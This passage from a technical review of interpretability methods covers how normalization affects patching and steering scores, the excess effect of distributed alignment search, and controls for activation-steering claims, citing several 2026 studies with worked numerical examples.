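Mazaheri also points out that one can multiply the stream at any depth by a positive constant and adjust the weights so that the network computes the same function. A score that depends on this constant, such as the raw length of a write, therefore has no meaning by itself. This is another reason to divide that length by the length of the state.

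*Readout ≠ Recovery* (Juanico, 2026) tested whether the final RMSNorm explains why readouts differ from behaviour in Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a model that locates objects in images by writing out the numbers that define a box. Juanico ranked the 2,560 coordinates of the final state by how much they contributed to those numbers, then masked the object in the image and restored the top-ranked coordinates to their original values. Restoring the top 250 recovered 3.3% of the lost accuracy, compared with 3.0% for random coordinates. Restoring the top 500 recovered 10.6%, compared with 8.8%.

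Juanico tested whether the final RMSNorm explains why two rankings of coordinates differ, one based on the field name that introduces the box and the other on usefulness for repair. The top 500 coordinates in the two rankings had an overlap of 0.705. Carrying the readout directions back through the norm's derivative, which includes the projection term, gave an overlap of 0.713. For sets of 1,000 and 1,280 coordinates, the overlap changed by +0.001 and −0.004. The final norm is therefore not the main reason the rankings differ, though norms inside the network could still contribute.

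### Gradients that cover the whole edit

The gradient estimate used in attribution patching covers an entire write, and it includes every later denominator unless the experimenter freezes them.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares this estimate with correlational scores. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually look for features whose activity rises and falls with a behaviour, then steer or ablate those features. The paper tests whether these correlations predict the effect of ablating a feature in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B.

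The gradient predicted the right sign for 91 to 97% of the ablations that had any effect, depending on the model. A linear probe on the feature's activity at the last token was right for 17 to 35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because many features were active only at earlier tokens. It predicted zero effect for those features, and Guo, Li and Chen counted a prediction of zero as wrong.

One prompt to Gemma-2-9B began a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the feature that a correlational method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although the edit vector was only a quarter as long. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches between rank and effect are.

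The gradient is reliable only for moderate edits. When Guo, Li and Chen steered along a feature by its largest observed activation, the gradient nearly always had the right sign. At five times that strength, the true effect per unit of steering differed from the gradient estimate by more than half for most features. Changes in the normalization denominators would contribute to this error, but so would attention and the MLPs, and the study does not separate their contributions.

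### When part of a state has more effect than the whole

Whole-state patching copies the entire state at one site from a source run into a base run. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) instead learns a direction and copies only the part of the state along it. Published studies often report that copying only this part changes the output more than copying the whole state, and treat this as a sign that DAS has isolated the concept.

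Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that the excess has a simpler geometric explanation. Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and w the gradient of the output with respect to the state. To first order,

effect of the whole state = w·Δ

effect of the part along a unit direction d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

The effects of a write's components along any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole write. One component can therefore have a larger effect than the whole write only if the others together move the output in the opposite direction.

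When Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), copying the whole state changes the output by 1. Copying along a direction d halfway between Δ and w moves the state by 0.854 in the first coordinate and 0.354 in the second, which changes the output by 1.207. The effect is larger because the second coordinate moves, even though the two runs do not differ there and replacing the input would never move it. Copying the part perpendicular to d as well moves the output back by 0.207.

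If all pairs of runs share one readout direction, the largest possible effect of a single direction is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ) × the effect of the whole state

where θ is the angle between the average Δ and that readout direction. For tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, so the formula allows about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Copying the entire final state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. DAS trained with the usual cross-entropy loss exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations, with per-model medians of 1.64 to 3.00 times the effect. When they changed only the training objective, to target the effect of replacing the input, the learned direction's effect came within a median of 3% of that target. The excess therefore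 comes mainly from the cross-entropy objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects.

Normalization contributes little to the excess at this site. In every model except Gemma-2-9B, only the final norm and the output matrix follow the final state. The first-order calculation treats this last step as linear for each pair, and its median difference from the true total was at most 3.8% in each of these models, so the excess would appear even if the final denominator never changed. Gemma-2-9B also caps its logits, and the approximation was less accurate there.

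Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 sites (combinations of layer and word position) in six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them, or 90%. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small. Much of DAS's additional effect came through attention, since freezing the attention weights after the patched site removed 58% of it while preserving 90% of the effect of whole-state patching.

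The whole state is not a perfect reference inside the network either. In Pythia-410M, copying the whole state at two words restored about 120% of the effect of replacing the input, because the patch mixed states from two different runs. A site may also have an effect only when another site changes with it (an interaction effect). Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore patch each site both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger effect as the reference. They advise against treating a learned effect above this reference as stronger evidence. If the reference is zero or negative, they would not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

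### Controls for steering claims

A change in behaviour after steering does not by itself show that the vector's direction mattered. To help determine whether it did, researchers use three kinds of control: steering strengths set relative to the state, random directions and reversed directions.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) shows why steering strength should be measured on a common scale. The study steered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. With unscaled vectors, a fixed coefficient and a fixed layer, steering seemed to become more effective as models grew. But the vectors were 12 to 27% as long as the state, with no clear relation to model size, so the same coefficient gave a different relative strength in each model.

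Wu and colleagues then set the strength as a fraction of the state's length and chose the layer and strength on one group of concepts before testing on another. Steering worked at every model size, and its effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. This shows no clear trend, but a moderate rise remains possible. The scoring was also a problem, in addition to the dose. When they kept the unscaled vectors and the fixed layer but scored a logit difference instead of the probability of a single token, the trend was again not significant.

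To pass the test, a concept's vector must raise the log-probability of the target relative to a control, such as Paris relative to Tokyo. The control's vector must lower it, and random vectors must not raise it. Depending on the model, 71% to 100% of the 24 concepts passed.

Random vectors of the same length are the most common control. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports steering along a learned direction on 617 questions, at 5% of the average state length. A random direction lowered the result by 0.8 percentage points, and a direction orthogonal to the learned one lowered it by 0.3. Neither change was significant.

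Reblitz-Richardson describes a claim that failed this control. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a "harmfulness" direction had appeared to flip 23% of its replies between refusing and complying. In a later test with 100 prompts, the harm vector flipped no replies at either half the state's length or its full length, though it consistently moved the margins towards the safe side. Random vectors of the same lengths pushed the margins towards zero, and the 95th percentile of their flip rates over 20 vectors was 61% at half length and 83% at full length. Damage to the output had therefore raised the flip count. Dividing by the normalization denominator cannot change a margin's sign, so the flips also required new content from the random vectors or from the blocks that responded to them.

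A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is a weak comparison, because it mostly points where the model's states hardly vary. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses two stricter families of random vectors. It makes the first by randomly mixing the eight directions in which the states vary most. It makes the second by taking the differences between the same pairs of examples used for the real vector, randomly reversing the sign of each difference, and averaging them. These sign-randomized vectors can still be partly aligned with the real one, so a small gap between them does not prove that the real vector is unspecific.

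Raj added two controls to the random vectors described earlier. The first used steering vectors computed from shuffled labels. The second used random vectors scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. Neither had much effect on the target behaviour. The second control is particularly useful here because it compares vectors by their effects in a full run, including any effect through the normalization denominators.

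Steering can also favour a particular answer label instead of the trait it stands for. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests this by changing how the answers encode the trait. The average standardized effect, after subtracting the effects of five random vectors of equal length, was 4.94 with the original labels and 0.00 with reversed ones. If the vector had affected only the trait, reversing the labels should not have changed the size of the effect.

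Steering with both v and −v can help separate the effect of the vector's content from the effect of lengthening the state. If v is orthogonal to the state, both lengthen the state by the same amount. Adding (4, −4, 2) to (2, 4, 4) lowers the second normalized coordinate from 0.67 to 0, and subtracting it raises the coordinate to 0.94. Half the difference between these results is −0.47, the contribution of the vector itself. Their average is 0.47, which is 0.20 below the original value because normalization divides the original content by a larger length.

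This separation is exact only for the next block's input and only for an orthogonal vector. In a full run, later blocks can also have the same nonlinear response to both signs. Shu used reversal as a control in an experiment that removed the direction representing matching attributes and replaced it with a version estimated from other names. In all three models, the replacement restored the margin better than a reversed version or a random vector of equal length.

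A vector that passes all these controls gives the experimenter a specific way to change behaviour. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues, this does not yet show that the model itself uses the vector to represent the concept.

### Matching the score to the question

The scores in this table measure different aspects of the same intervention. The example writes (5, 10, 18) to the state (2, 4, 4) and is scored at the first coordinate.

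| Question | Suitable score | Example | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the intervention write? | the raw write along a direction, with its length relative to the state | +5 | the denominator and all later responses |
| What does the next block read? | the normalized state with the write minus the normalized state without it | −2/27 = −0.07 | later blocks and the raw length that the skip path preserves |
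| What changes with the denominator frozen? | the write divided by the original denominator, or a run that reuses recorded denominators | +5/6 = +0.83 | the rescaling of everything else in the state |
| What changes in the full run? | the logit difference or behaviour with and without the intervention, compared with controls of equal length | depends on the rest of the model | the path by which the effect arose |
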